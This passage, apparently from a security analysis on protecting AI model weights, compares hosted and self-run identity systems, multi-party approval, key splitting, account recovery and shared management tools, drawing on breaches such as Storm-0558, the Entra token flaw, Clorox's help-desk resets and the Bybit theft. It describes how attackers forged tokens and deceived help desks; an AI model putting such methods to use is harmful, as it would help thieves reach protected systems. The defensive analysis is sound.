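Many research tools accept tokens but can't check certificates. A company that uses them also needs an identity provider that checks the card and issues a token. The company could have a vendor host this service and let researchers log in with the company's own cards, but the weight environment would then accept any token with the vendor's signature. An attacker who can forge a token, as in the SolarWinds breach, can skip the card check.

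The stolen cloud signing key described in the first section belonged to Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group linked to China. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it still replaced this type of key by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys at a shared address without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, the stolen key could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's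 hosted email service.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other major cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This weakens the idea that a large vendor will always manage keys better than a small team, though a small team could also forget to replace an old key.

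In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any Entra ID tenant. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services used special tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which tenant a token came from. Mollema could request one of these tokens in a test tenant and use it to impersonate an administrator in another.

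No customer setting could have blocked the attack, because these tokens bypassed the access rules. Reading a tenant's directory in this way left no logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report and found no sign of abuse. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

The flaw would have exposed even the design in the previous section, a second tenant with cloud-only accounts, no guests and no outside applications. Mollema thought an attacker in the ordinary public cloud probably could not have reached Microsoft's national clouds, because these use their own signing keys, but had no way to test this. If that is right, separate signing keys gave more protection than separate tenants.

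Identity vendors can also expose customers through their support services. In 2023, intruders got into the support system of Okta, which had also been breached in 2022, and found session tokens in files that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting.

### Failures in systems that companies run themselves

The SolarWinds attackers forged logins with signing certificates from their victims' own sign-on servers, so running the identity provider in-house did not protect those victims. DigiNotar ran its own certificate authority and was also breached. In both cases, the intruders reached the identity system through the rest of the organization's network. A company that runs its own identity provider on ordinary corporate servers and with ordinary administrators takes on all the work of running it but gains little independence.

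These cases help compare how each approach works in practice, but they can't show which fails more often, because they don't include the hosted and self-operated systems that nobody broke into.

A vendor can usually apply a fix faster. Microsoft fixed the Entra flaw for all its customers in three days, while RAND's SL2 benchmark gives a company up to 21 days to install security updates on its own production systems. Flaws in self-hosted identity products can be just as serious, and the company remains exposed until it installs the fix. However, it can keep the server off the internet, so an attacker has to get inside the network before using the flaw. A company can also neglect its own servers. Fox-IT, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, found that DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated software and that the servers it investigated had no antivirus protection.

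Staffing also favors the vendor, at least for daily operations. A small company might have only one engineer who understands its certificate authority, and would be in trouble if that person left. But a vendor's larger staff does not prevent every serious flaw. Joyce (2024), a member of the board that investigated Microsoft, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* significant efforts by the company to improve its basic security. But Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the Entra flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft launched in response to such problems.

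Monitoring depends on who has the records. In the Storm-0558 case, the US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a custom alert and logs available only with a more expensive license. Most other victims had to wait for Microsoft to tell them. A company that runs its own system can record every certificate and token it issues, but those records should go to a machine that the identity system's administrators can't change. The company should also compare the records daily with the issuing officers' register. DigiNotar had a similar check, but it wasn't working when the intruder issued the first false certificates.

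Identity vendors attract skilled attackers because one stolen key can open many customers' systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports links between the hacking group Storm-0558 and the 2009 attacks on Google and other companies, as well as the 2011 attack on RSA, a maker of login devices. The group behind the 2009 attacks looked for login source code, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their signing keys. An AI company that runs its own identity system can avoid attacks aimed at a vendor's other customers, but it will still attract attackers who want its weights.

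Outages are a risk with either approach. When a hosted provider is down, the company can't log in through it and has little control over the repair. Certificate logins can continue without a vendor or an internet connection as long as the revocation data is valid, but the company has to fix its own failures. After an outage, Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys, which is a warning for any company running its own system. Staff who have never practiced replacing a signing key will be tempted to leave an old one in use.

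### When a self-operated system is worth the risk

The earlier calculation also helps show how well a company has to run its own system. With yearly takeover chances of 10 percent for the corporate system and 5 percent for the separate one, and a 2 percent chance of a common-cause failure, requiring both systems left a total risk of about 2.5 percent.

Suppose that half of the common-cause risk came from a vendor that both systems shared. Removing that vendor would cut the common-cause risk to 1 percent. If the weight environment still required both systems, the yearly chance of a takeover of the company's own system could rise to 15 percent, three times the original figure, before the total risk returned to 2.5 percent.

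A company aiming for SL4 has far less room for error. If an intruder already controls the corporate system, the total risk with the shared vendor is 6.9 percent. Running its own system lowers that risk only if the system's yearly chance of takeover is below about 6 percent, which a poorly run system could easily exceed. The company could also rent the second system from a different vendor. This would remove the shared vendor and require less expertise, but the company would then depend on the second vendor's signing keys.

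RAND advises companies to do more work in-house starting at SL3, which supports this design as long as the company uses standard certificate software and hardware security modules instead of building its own.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also gives a more specific reason to move away from hosted services. Under the benchmark, information critical to the security of the weights, such as encryption keys, should not be on machines shared with other organizations, and no third-party service should have access to the weights. RAND does not explicitly apply either rule to identity providers. But if a vendor's signing key can open the weight environment, it is probably as critical as an encryption key, and a standard hosted service keeps it on shared systems.

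The company's own identity provider gives less protection if the weights are in a public cloud. Researchers may log in to the servers with the company's smart cards, but the cloud vendor's identity service still controls who can manage those servers and their storage. On Azure, the Entra flaw would still have put both at risk. A company could limit the damage by keeping the keys that decrypt the weights outside that cloud account, although the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. To remove the dependence on the vendor completely, the company would have to run the weight environment on infrastructure it manages itself.

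At SL5, the company practically has to run its own root and issuing certificate authorities and its own login service inside the isolated network. Staff would also have to bring in software updates and any outside revocation data on removable media, and check each delivery before installing it.

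## Requiring several approvers who are checked by different systems

A separate login keeps an intruder in the corporate identity system from posing as a researcher. Another position is that researchers can keep their corporate logins if sensitive actions require independent approval. The weight environment blocks each such action until other people approve it, and at least one of them must prove their identity through a system that corporate administrators don't control.

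With this approach, only the approvers need separate credentials. A company at RAND's SL3 limits could have up to 170 people with flexible or direct access to the weights, but it might need only ten approvers. Ten separate credentials are much easier to manage than 170, and researchers can keep using their everyday tools. A second person may also catch a legitimate user who decides to steal the weights, which a separate login can't do.

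### How an approval runs

Engineers call this multi-party authorization, a rule that an action runs only after two or more people have approved it. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a new data center. A well-designed system would handle the request like this:

1. The engineer submits a request that names the exact action, including the model, the destination and the number of copies.
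2. The engineer gives a reason by citing a work ticket. The system checks that the ticket exists and covers this work.
3. Each approver reads the request and signs it with a private key. The signature covers the full text of the request, so nobody can reuse it for another model or destination.
4. The weight environment verifies the signatures and allows that one action for a limited time, say two hours.
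5. The system records the request, the reason and the signatures in a log that none of these people can edit.

How much an approval is worth depends partly on how broad it is. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, compares broad and narrow approvals. A broad approval might let someone join a group with access to live systems, and the approver then has no say in what that person does there. With a narrow approval, the approver knows much more precisely what they are authorizing.

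At SL3, RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance. At least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code. RAND warns against ways around this rule, such as a "force submit" feature or direct access to the files. Direct access would also undermine a two-person rule for the weights, because a storage administrator who can read the files could bypass the approval tool.

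### When one provider checks every approver

An intruder with the corporate signing key can pose as both the requester and the approver. Adding approvers doesn't help, because the intruder can forge a token for each of them, and the log will show a normal approval.

The intruder may not need the forged approvals, because the approval requirement is a setting that can be changed. Google's services share an authorization framework, and Barrett and colleagues explain that a single configuration change can require approval for chosen actions across all of them. A similar change could presumably remove the requirement. If corporate administrators can edit that configuration, an intruder who takes over one of their accounts can too.

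Ordinary multi-party authorization therefore protects against one stolen account or one dishonest employee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's two-party rule makes the compromise of "any one user account" less likely to expose the weights.

Requiring several approvers can stop an intruder who controls the identity provider only if at least one required approver has a credential, a device and a recovery procedure outside that provider's control. The weight environment also has to check that approver's signature itself. If it instead accepts a message from a corporate tool saying that everyone has approved, the intruder can send that message.

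### One approver with a separate root

The most direct remedy is to give the approvers smart cards with certificates from the weight environment's own root, as in the fully separate design. An intruder in the corporate system can then send a request in a researcher's name but can't sign it as an approver.

The approver will still see a request from a real researcher's account, probably with a plausible reason, and may well sign it. They therefore need to confirm the request with the researcher in person, or by calling a number they keep outside the corporate directory. Email or chat isn't safe for this, because the intruder may be the one who replies.

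Approval also comes before the work, so it can't control everything that follows. If a researcher gets permission for an eight-hour interactive session, malware on the researcher's laptop can use the session too. Approving one specific job avoids much of this problem, but researchers often don't know in the morning what they will want to run in the afternoon.

### Google's three-factor authorization

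Barrett and colleagues were also concerned that approvers in a large organization often all use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise the rest. A classic remedy is to give people a second workstation for sensitive work. In Google's experience, people end up wanting similar features on both machines, and the second set is expensive and hard to sustain once the problem is no longer "top of mind for management". A company that plans to issue dedicated laptops for weight access should expect the same problems.

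Google's alternative, three-factor authorization, uses a hardened phone. When an engineer sends a risky command from a managed workstation, the receiving system waits for a signed message from a separate approval service. The message confirms that the service showed the command on the engineer's phone and that the engineer accepted it. Phones are somewhat easier to harden than workstations, and Google found that employees are more tolerant of restrictions on phones, such as a short list of permitted apps.

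In three-factor authorization, the engineer who issues a command also confirms it on a second device, such as a phone, so a dishonest engineer can approve their own command. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining this check with a second person's approval. An intruder in the identity provider could still get past both checks if employees register their phones by logging in with their corporate accounts.

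| What the attacker has | A colleague approves through corporate sign-on | The requester confirms on a hardened phone | An approver signs with a separate root and device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One researcher's workstation | Should stop the attack | Should stop the attack | Should stop the attack |
| Most corporate workstations | Fails | Should stop the attack | Should stop the attack |
| The cooperation of one researcher | Should stop the attack | Fails | Should stop the attack |
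| The corporate identity provider | Fails | Works only if the provider can't register phones | Works unless the intruder deceives the approver |
| The cooperation of the researcher and every approver | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Splitting a key among several people

An administrator may be able to override an approval tool, the software that checks whether enough people have agreed. A company can avoid this by splitting a cryptographic key into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to use it. This is called a *k*-of-*n* scheme.

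In a 2-of-3 scheme, suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, such as 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. It gives three custodians the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two custodians can work out the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One custodian alone has only one point, and lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

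The third share lets the company use the key when one custodian is away. If each custodian is unavailable one day in ten, independently of the others, a company that has two custodians and needs both can't use the key on 19 percent of days. With the 2-of-3 scheme, this falls to 2.8 percent. But the third share also gives an attacker another person to target. If each share has a 10 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets the two needed rises from 1 percent with two custodians to 2.8 percent with three.

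If the company encrypts its stored weights with a key split among several custodians, an intruder can't decrypt them by changing a permission. The custodians have to keep their shares on devices that corporate administrators can't access. The machine that combines the shares also needs protection, because it briefly holds the whole key. Servers running the model have already decrypted the weights, so a split key is more useful for backups and new copies than for a model in daily use.

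### Waiting before a change takes effect

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and adopting a change to the code through which people use the weights, so that several people can see each change and block it. RAND reasons that an attacker with access to several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives those employees time to notice an approval they never gave.

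RAND applies this buffer to code, not to requests for access. A company could extend it to rare actions such as copying the weights, where a day's wait does little harm. An intruder who controls corporate email can delete the alerts, so they have to reach people some other way, for example on a screen that the weight environment controls in the approvers' office.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though transfers from the affected wallet needed several people's signatures. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

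The signers had separate keys, but they all reviewed the transfer through the same web interface, made by a company called Safe. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface's code, so the signers saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets while signing a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Their hardware devices displayed the real transaction only as technical data that was hard to interpret.

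The attackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys. Each signature was genuine and covered one exact transaction, but the signers misunderstood what that transaction would do. Adding more signers would probably have made little difference if they had relied on the same page.

If all approvers of weight access see the request through a single corporate website, they could all make the same mistake. At least one approver should read the request on a device that decodes the signed data itself, using software that doesn't come from that website. This is much easier when requests are narrow, because an approver can check "copy this model to this site, once" on a small screen, but not a thousand lines of code.

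### Two-person rules in the SL5 draft and at AI companies

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. They require dual authorization for any operation on the weights, and one of the two approvers must be a custodian from the top level. The company would interview custodians and their references, rescreen the custodians every 13 months and monitor their work intensively. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as the threat may demand, which is one of their reasons for requiring a second person.

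The draft lets companies enforce the rule with either split keys or an approval workflow. The choice matters if an intruder controls the identity provider, because a workflow that relies on corporate sign-on would accept a forged login as the custodian's. The draft also calls for two authorized people to be present at all times in rooms that house protected systems. This rule is harder to bypass remotely because a forged token can't substitute for a person's physical presence.

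Anthropic's two-party rule covers some insiders whom its ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop. The standard's scope excludes insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Requiring a second person may still deter them, but Anthropic did not claim that the rule would stop a determined insider. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work.

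Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If a company counted an AI model's review as one of the required approvals, it would have to protect the model's machine account from corporate administrators, just as it protects a human approver's credential.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a goal of substantially hardening its internal systems by July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not cover how approvers log in, though Anthropic removed some details that could help attackers. It is also unclear how OpenAI checks the people who approve access to its weight storage.

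### Approval fatigue, emergencies and collusion

People who approve the same kind of request all day tend to stop reading. If 170 people each renewed their access every day and an approver spent three minutes on each request, the checks would take eight and a half hours a day, and nearly all the requests would be legitimate. The company would do better to save independent approval for rare actions, such as copying weights, adding users or changing the approval rules. But everyday access then depends on the login again. For a company aiming for SL4, this is a strong reason to use independent approval in addition to a separate login rather than in place of one.

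Approvers may also find it hard to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who doubts a request but doesn't want to refuse a manager or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer such cases to a security team afterward and having an independent person audit a share of all approvals. RAND's requirement for executive approval could add to this pressure if the executive signs first, so the executive should probably sign last.

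Waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency, as the NIST text in the SL5 draft recognizes. But many emergencies involving weights call for closing access, and a company can let one security engineer do that alone. It would then require several approvals only for reopening access.

Staff sometimes need to get in quickly, for example to repair a failed service. Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting this emergency, or "break-glass", access to the engineers responsible for keeping services running. On a zero trust network, they also recommend allowing it only from "panic rooms", which are locations with extra physical access controls. At Google, a team might review the past week's uses together, since colleagues are well placed to notice someone who keeps opening things they don't need.

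Even good authentication does not help if the requester and the approvers are working together. NIST suggests rotating approval duties, which makes it harder for a dishonest researcher to count on a particular partner but gives an outside recruiter more people to approach. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for and invent a story that suits an employee's beliefs, so an approver may help a thief while believing the cause is good.

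An approver from another team is less likely to do the researcher a favor, but may not understand the request well enough to question it. A company could require one approver from the researcher's team and a custodian from outside it, though each request would then need an extra signature.

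## Help desks and account recovery as a way across

When researchers or approvers lose a card, break it or forget its PIN, someone has to decide whether the person asking for a replacement is the real owner. An attacker who passes this check gets a working credential without stealing a card or forging a signature, so a login is only as secure as the weakest way to replace its credentials. SC Media, a security trade publication, points out that this fraud is also hard to spot in the logs, which show a genuine support account registering a new device as usual.

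### One help desk for two systems

A lawsuit by Clorox, an American maker of household goods, shows how a help desk can connect otherwise separate systems. According to Business Today (2025), the IT contractor Cognizant had handled Clorox's service desk since 2013. Intruders attacked Clorox in August 2023, and Clorox sued Cognizant two years later.

According to the complaint, as reported by The Record, one caller asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's virtual private network (VPN), and the caller said they had no password for that either. The agent reset both passwords without checking who was calling. Over several calls, according to SecurityWeek, Cognizant's staff also reset the second factors for both Okta and Microsoft logins. The same help desk could therefore give a caller access to both systems, although they were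 separate products from different vendors.

The intruders then changed the phone numbers that received login codes, turned off security tools and copied sensitive files, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox put its losses at $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs. This is Clorox's account, which it supported with what it says are transcripts of the calls. Cognizant denies the charge, according to *Clorox sues Cognizant for USD 380 million over 2023 cyberattack*.

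Clorox's own rules were also weak. Agents were supposed to use a verification tool, but if it was unavailable, they could ask for the manager's name and the account's username instead. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, tells help desks to reject requests that rest only on an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because attackers already have such details from earlier breaches.

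The same call would work on a help desk that also replaced cards for a weight environment. The earlier calculation counted a shared desk only as a way for corporate takeovers to spread to the weights. A shared desk also raises *s*, the chance of a direct takeover, because a caller can deceive it without first breaking into anything.

### Phone numbers and managers' email

A company can hire separate support staff for the weights and still leave the two systems connected through the information those staff rely on. If they call a researcher back on the number in the corporate directory, an intruder who controls the directory can change the number first. Criminals can also persuade a mobile carrier to move a number to their own SIM card (a SIM swap).

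Asking the researcher's manager to approve the request by corporate email has a similar weakness, because an intruder in the mail system can answer as the manager.

Mandiant recommends stricter checks when the risk is high. The caller holds a government ID next to their face on a live video call, and the help desk agent compares the name with the corporate record. Before resetting a password, the agent also gets approval from the employee's manager through another channel and calls the employee back on a known number. If video isn't possible, the employee may have to appear in person.

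These checks should stop a criminal who has only personal data. An intruder in the corporate identity system is harder to stop, because the name, phone number and manager's account used in them may all come from systems the intruder controls. The weight team therefore needs its own register of names, photographs and phone numbers, which corporate administrators can't edit.

### What callers have obtained

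Scattered Spider is a criminal group known for deceiving help desks. The FBI and six other agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK published the joint advisory *Scattered Spider* in 2023 and last updated it in July 2025. According to the advisory, the group targets large companies and their contracted help desks, often over several calls. The callers first learn what a desk requires for a password reset, then collect that information about a particular employee. They then persuade the desk to reset the password or move the employee's second factor to a device the callers control. The advisory recommends phishing-resistant logins and staff training, but it gives help desks no procedure for checking a caller.

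MGM Resorts, a casino operator, expected a 2023 attack to cut its third-quarter results by about $100 million, according to Trusona, which sells identity checks. Trusona thinks the 2025 attacks on British retailers followed the same pattern, in which callers persuaded a help desk to reset passwords or second factors.

The BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports that the attackers targeted Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods within two weeks. In response, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Incidents impacting retailers* advises reviewing how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords. The advice suggests that help desks played a part in the attacks, but it doesn't establish what a caller obtained from each retailer.

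In 2026, many callers posed as the help desk instead of calling it. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that phoned employees on their personal mobiles and told them to switch to passkeys, a phishing-resistant way to log in. The employees entered their passwords and codes on a fake sign-on page, and the attackers immediately used them on the real one. The attackers then registered their own device so they could keep logging in. In one case, they downloaded more than a million files.

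Google linked this group to 18 Bitcoin wallets holding about $10.7 million in payments from January to May, according to *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026). By August the hackers had targeted more than 200 firms, according to *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026). *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that similar attacks by several groups increased sharply around that time. One of those groups was still active in late November, according to *Vishing Gang Uses Fake Login Pages to Steal MFA Codes* (CyberSec24, 2026).

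Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026) describes an August 2026 attack on ReliaQuest, a security company, that was stopped by a device check. The caller had a password and an approved login prompt, and got into the company's sign-on dashboard, but could go no further without a trusted device. A weight environment that accepts only its own laptops would have similar protection, as long as a help desk can't register a new laptop over the phone.

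All of these attackers were criminals, and none of the methods described here required an unknown software flaw. An SL3 attacker could therefore use a careless replacement process to breach a company that has separated its identity systems to reach SL4.

### NIST's recovery rules

The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recognizes four general ways to recover an account. An organization can use another method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyzes the risk and documents the method.

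| Method | Main rules | Possible link to the corporate system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved recovery code | At least 64 random bits, which the user keeps offline and can use once | The user stores a copy in corporate files |
| Issued recovery code | At least six digits, valid for 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the contiguous US | Corporate email or a phone number from the directory |
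| Recovery contact | A code goes to a trusted associate, who may get an extra 24 hours to pass it on | The associate's corporate email |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves their identity again, to the same standard as at enrollment | Corporate personnel records |

NIST sets different requirements for three levels of login strength, called authentication assurance levels. The highest, AAL3, requires a phishing-resistant device that never releases its private key. Anyone adding a new AAL3 key to such an account must first log in at AAL3, which would stop a caller who has captured only a password and a text-message code.

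Recovery is the exception for people who can no longer log in at that level. Unless the company enrolled the user under NIST's strictest identity check, an AAL3 account has the same recovery rules as an AAL2 account. Those rules accept two codes if they come from different methods. One could be an issued code sent to the researcher's corporate email, and the other could go to the corporate email of a manager who serves as the recovery contact. An intruder who controls corporate email could read both codes and register a new key.

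NIST also requires a notice to the user after every recovery. For AAL3 accounts, the notice must also go to any postal address on file. A letter is hard for a remote attacker to intercept, but it may arrive after the theft.

The rules are stricter for users who enrolled in person under the strongest identity check, because the organization has to match their biometrics, such as face or fingerprints, with the sample it took at enrollment. A company that enrolls researchers in person should choose this option and keep the samples outside the corporate system.

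### A researcher loses a card while traveling

Suppose a researcher at a conference loses their card on Monday morning and returns to the office on Friday. They had planned to work on the weights on a dedicated laptop for four hours a day from Monday to Thursday.

The researcher should first report the loss so that the weight team can suspend the card. At SL2, RAND calls for reporting to be very easy and blameless. NIST requires only one authentication factor, such as a password, to report a loss. A false report could lock the researcher out, but it couldn't let anyone in. NIST considers a stolen credential that still works the greater danger in most cases.

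The hours lost after that depend on the recovery design. The estimates below assume that the researcher works eight hours a day at the office, a courier delivers a replacement during the 48-hour waiting period, and enrolling as a new user takes five working days.

| Design | Hours of work lost | What an attacker could exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help desk reset by phone | About 1 | A convincing call, a hijacked phone number or a manager's mailbox |
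| Spare hardware key in another bag | Less than 1 | Theft of the spare and its PIN |
| Spare hardware key in an office safe | 16 | Access to the safe and knowledge of the PIN |
| 48-hour wait with notice to the researcher | 8 | A false request that the researcher doesn't notice or understand |
| In-person reissue with two witnesses | 17 | An impostor who fools an officer and both witnesses, or collusion among them |
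| No recovery, so the researcher enrolls again | 56 | The enrollment process |

A spare key saves the most time without giving a help desk any power over the account. NIST encourages users to have at least two means of authentication for this reason. The company has to register the spare in advance, as carefully as the first key, and check now and then that the researcher still has it. The researcher should keep the two keys in separate places so that they aren't stolen together.

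The waiting period depends on the notice reaching someone who will object. A researcher on a long flight may not see it in time, and an intruder can delete it from corporate email. A researcher who does see the notice may also mistake it for a routine confirmation. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyzes a phishing kit that walks an employee through a fake passkey registration while the attacker registers a real one. Microsoft then sends a genuine notice, which the employee may take as confirmation of the registration they think they just completed. Okta had not observed this kit compromising a Microsoft account directly, but the trick would also work against a waiting period. The weight team should therefore speak to the researcher before it approves the request.

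Fraud is still possible with in-person reissue, but IDPro, an association of identity professionals, considers physical checks much harder to attack at scale. A group that can phone hundreds of employees from abroad would have to send someone to the office. The witnesses should know the researcher by sight and sign the request with their own cards, and the issuing system should be unable to make a card without their signatures. Clorox had a written rule, but the help desk agent could reset the passwords without following it.

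For most companies that allow remote work on weights, the best approach is probably to give each researcher a spare key to carry separately, and to reissue keys in person if both are lost.

### RAND's irrecoverable key policy

Taken strictly, RAND's SL5 ban on alternative access and key retrieval rules out phone resets and recovery codes, and perhaps spare keys too. Replacing a lost card in person seems to be allowed if the company cancels the lost card and creates a new key, because nobody retrieves the old key.

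The policy is riskier for the keys that decrypt the weights. If someone loses the only card that holds such a key, nobody can read that copy of the weights again. The 2-of-3 scheme from the previous section avoids this without a retrieval system. RAND accepts some loss of availability at SL5. For example, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem.

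Strict recovery is also less disruptive at SL5 than it appears from the table. A researcher can't reach an isolated network from a hotel, so losing the card there doesn't interrupt their work until Friday. Reissuing it in person then takes about an hour.

### Whether a small group makes strict recovery affordable

Suppose a company has 170 cardholders, the most that RAND's SL3 limits allow, and each loses or breaks a card once every three years and has no spare. That makes about 57 replacements a year. If six happen on trips like the one above, each takes 17 hours of the researcher's time. The other 51 take two hours each. An officer and two witnesses each spend half an hour on every replacement. The total is about 290 hours a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the group's working time.

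At the same rate, a company with 5,000 employees would need about seven replacements every working day across all its offices. It could reserve the strict process for people with weight access, but if their accounts remain in the corporate directory, that directory's administrators can still reset them. If only ten approvers have separate credentials, strict recovery would take even less work, but it would protect only the actions that need their approval.

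The claim is therefore right about the average cost, but some cases are harder. A second research office needs its own officer and witnesses, or its staff have to travel. An engineer who repairs the service at night can't wait for an appointment, so the company needs a colleague on call or a spare key at the site. Issuing officers will lose cards too, so the company needs enough officers to replace a card without the one who lost it.

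A senior executive who loses a card just before a launch may also demand an exception, as a manager might press for an approval. Requiring the witnesses' signatures helps here too, because then nobody on the phone can grant the request.

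## Shared management tools as hidden routes between separated systems

A company can issue every credential for its weight environment in person and still let corporate IT staff control that environment through shared management tools. These tools back up servers, install updates, and scan for malware. They have extensive rights on the machines they serve, and their operators usually log in with corporate accounts. If a tool serves both environments, an intruder in the corporate system may be able to use it to reach the weights without logging in to the weight environment.

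### The clean source principle

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* applies the clean source principle to such dependencies, requiring anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. A server that holds weights is therefore only as safe as the backup program installed on it, the people who operate that program and the directory that can reset their passwords.

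According to Microsoft, the clean source principle draws on two older security models. The Bell–LaPadula model stops secrets from flowing to people with a lower clearance, and the Biba model stops less trusted users from altering more trusted data. The principle is closer to Biba because it is about who can change a system.

Microsoft makes an exception for everyday work, such as opening company documents on a personal phone, but not for privileged work. Based on the incidents it has investigated, Microsoft disagrees with some vendors of access-management software who argue that their products make it safe to start a privileged session from a less trusted device. By the same reasoning, a researcher shouldn't open a session in the weight environment from the laptop they use for email, even through a hardened gateway.

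### Separation as a question about paths

A company can draw its control relationships as a directed graph, in which points (nodes) represent accounts, groups, machines and services, and an arrow (edge) from A to B means that A can control B. If A controls B and B controls C, then A also controls C.

Two identity systems are separate only if no path of arrows leads from a corporate node to the weight environment. Let *C* be the corporate nodes, *W* the nodes of the weight environment, and *R*(*C*) the nodes reachable from *C* by following arrows. Separation holds if *R*(*C*) ∩ *W* is empty.

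The easiest way to check for hidden routes is to start at the target and work backward. In *Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory*, a paper from the French agency ANSSI, Bouillot and Gras first find every node that directly controls the target. They then find every node that controls one of those, and repeat this until no new nodes appear.

Suppose a company has two directories with no trust between them, and researchers use separate cards for the weights. Its graph includes these arrows:

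- Corporate directory → backup administrators' accounts, because it can reset their passwords
- Backup administrators' accounts → backup server
- Backup server → weight login server, because the backup program there runs with full rights
- Weight administrators' workstation → weight login server
- Weight login server → weight storage, which accepts the logins it issues

A backward search from the weight storage finds the weight login server, then the backup server and the workstation, then the backup administrators' accounts, and finally the corporate directory. An intruder who controls the corporate directory can therefore reach the weights in four steps, even though neither directory accepts the other's logins.

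The company removes the corporate backup program from the login server and sets up a new backup server inside the weight environment. It then repeats the search and finds another path. The IT staff built the new server from the company's standard software package, which includes an agent for the corporate deployment tool, a program that runs on the machine and carries out instructions from a central server. The corporate directory controls the accounts of the deployment tool's administrators. Those administrators can install anything on the new backup server, which in turn controls the login server.

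Once the company removes that agent too, the search ends at the weight administrators and their workstation. But the old backups may still contain a copy of the login server's signing key, so the company also has to replace the key.

### Tools that commonly connect the two sides

ANSSI's *Back to Basics Trusted Core* (2026) lists systems that often belong to an organization's "trusted core", the resources that could give an attacker extensive control. These systems include update servers, hypervisors (software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server), backup storage, and the servers behind antivirus, backup and software deployment agents. Microsoft likewise warns that attackers who take over security and management tools can immediately turn them against critical systems.

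For a weight environment, these are the usual connections:

| Shared tool | What someone who controls it can do | How to remove or narrow the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device management | Install programs on laptops, change their settings or erase them | Manage weight laptops through a separate service |
| Endpoint security agents | Run commands with full rights on every protected machine | Run a separate console for weight machines |
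| Hypervisors | Read the memory and disks of the virtual machines they host | Use dedicated hypervisors outside the corporate directory |
| Backups | Copy keys out, or restore altered files | Encrypt backups before they leave, and check signatures before restoring |
| Monitoring | Use the monitoring agent to run commands | Send records out over a one-way link |
| Secrets stores | Take the passwords and keys that programs use to log in | Keep a separate store for weight systems |
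| Source code and build systems | Add code that later runs next to the weights | Review, build and sign code inside the weight environment |

Removing a shared security agent from the weight environment closes the path from the corporate security console, but administrators may then not notice an intruder who arrives some other way. The weight team therefore needs its own agent and console, and people to monitor them.

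The last row is the hardest to handle at an AI company, because researchers constantly bring in code written on corporate machines. A build system turns that code into a program, and someone who controls the build system can add instructions that reviewers of the source code never see.

RAND's 2024 report does not cover the secrecy of source code, though its two-person rule applies to changes to sensitive code. Control over changes matters more here than secrecy, because someone who can change the code may be able to make it copy the weights, while a thief who can only read it learns how the system works. The Hacktron researchers got no further than proposing a change to OpenAI's code.

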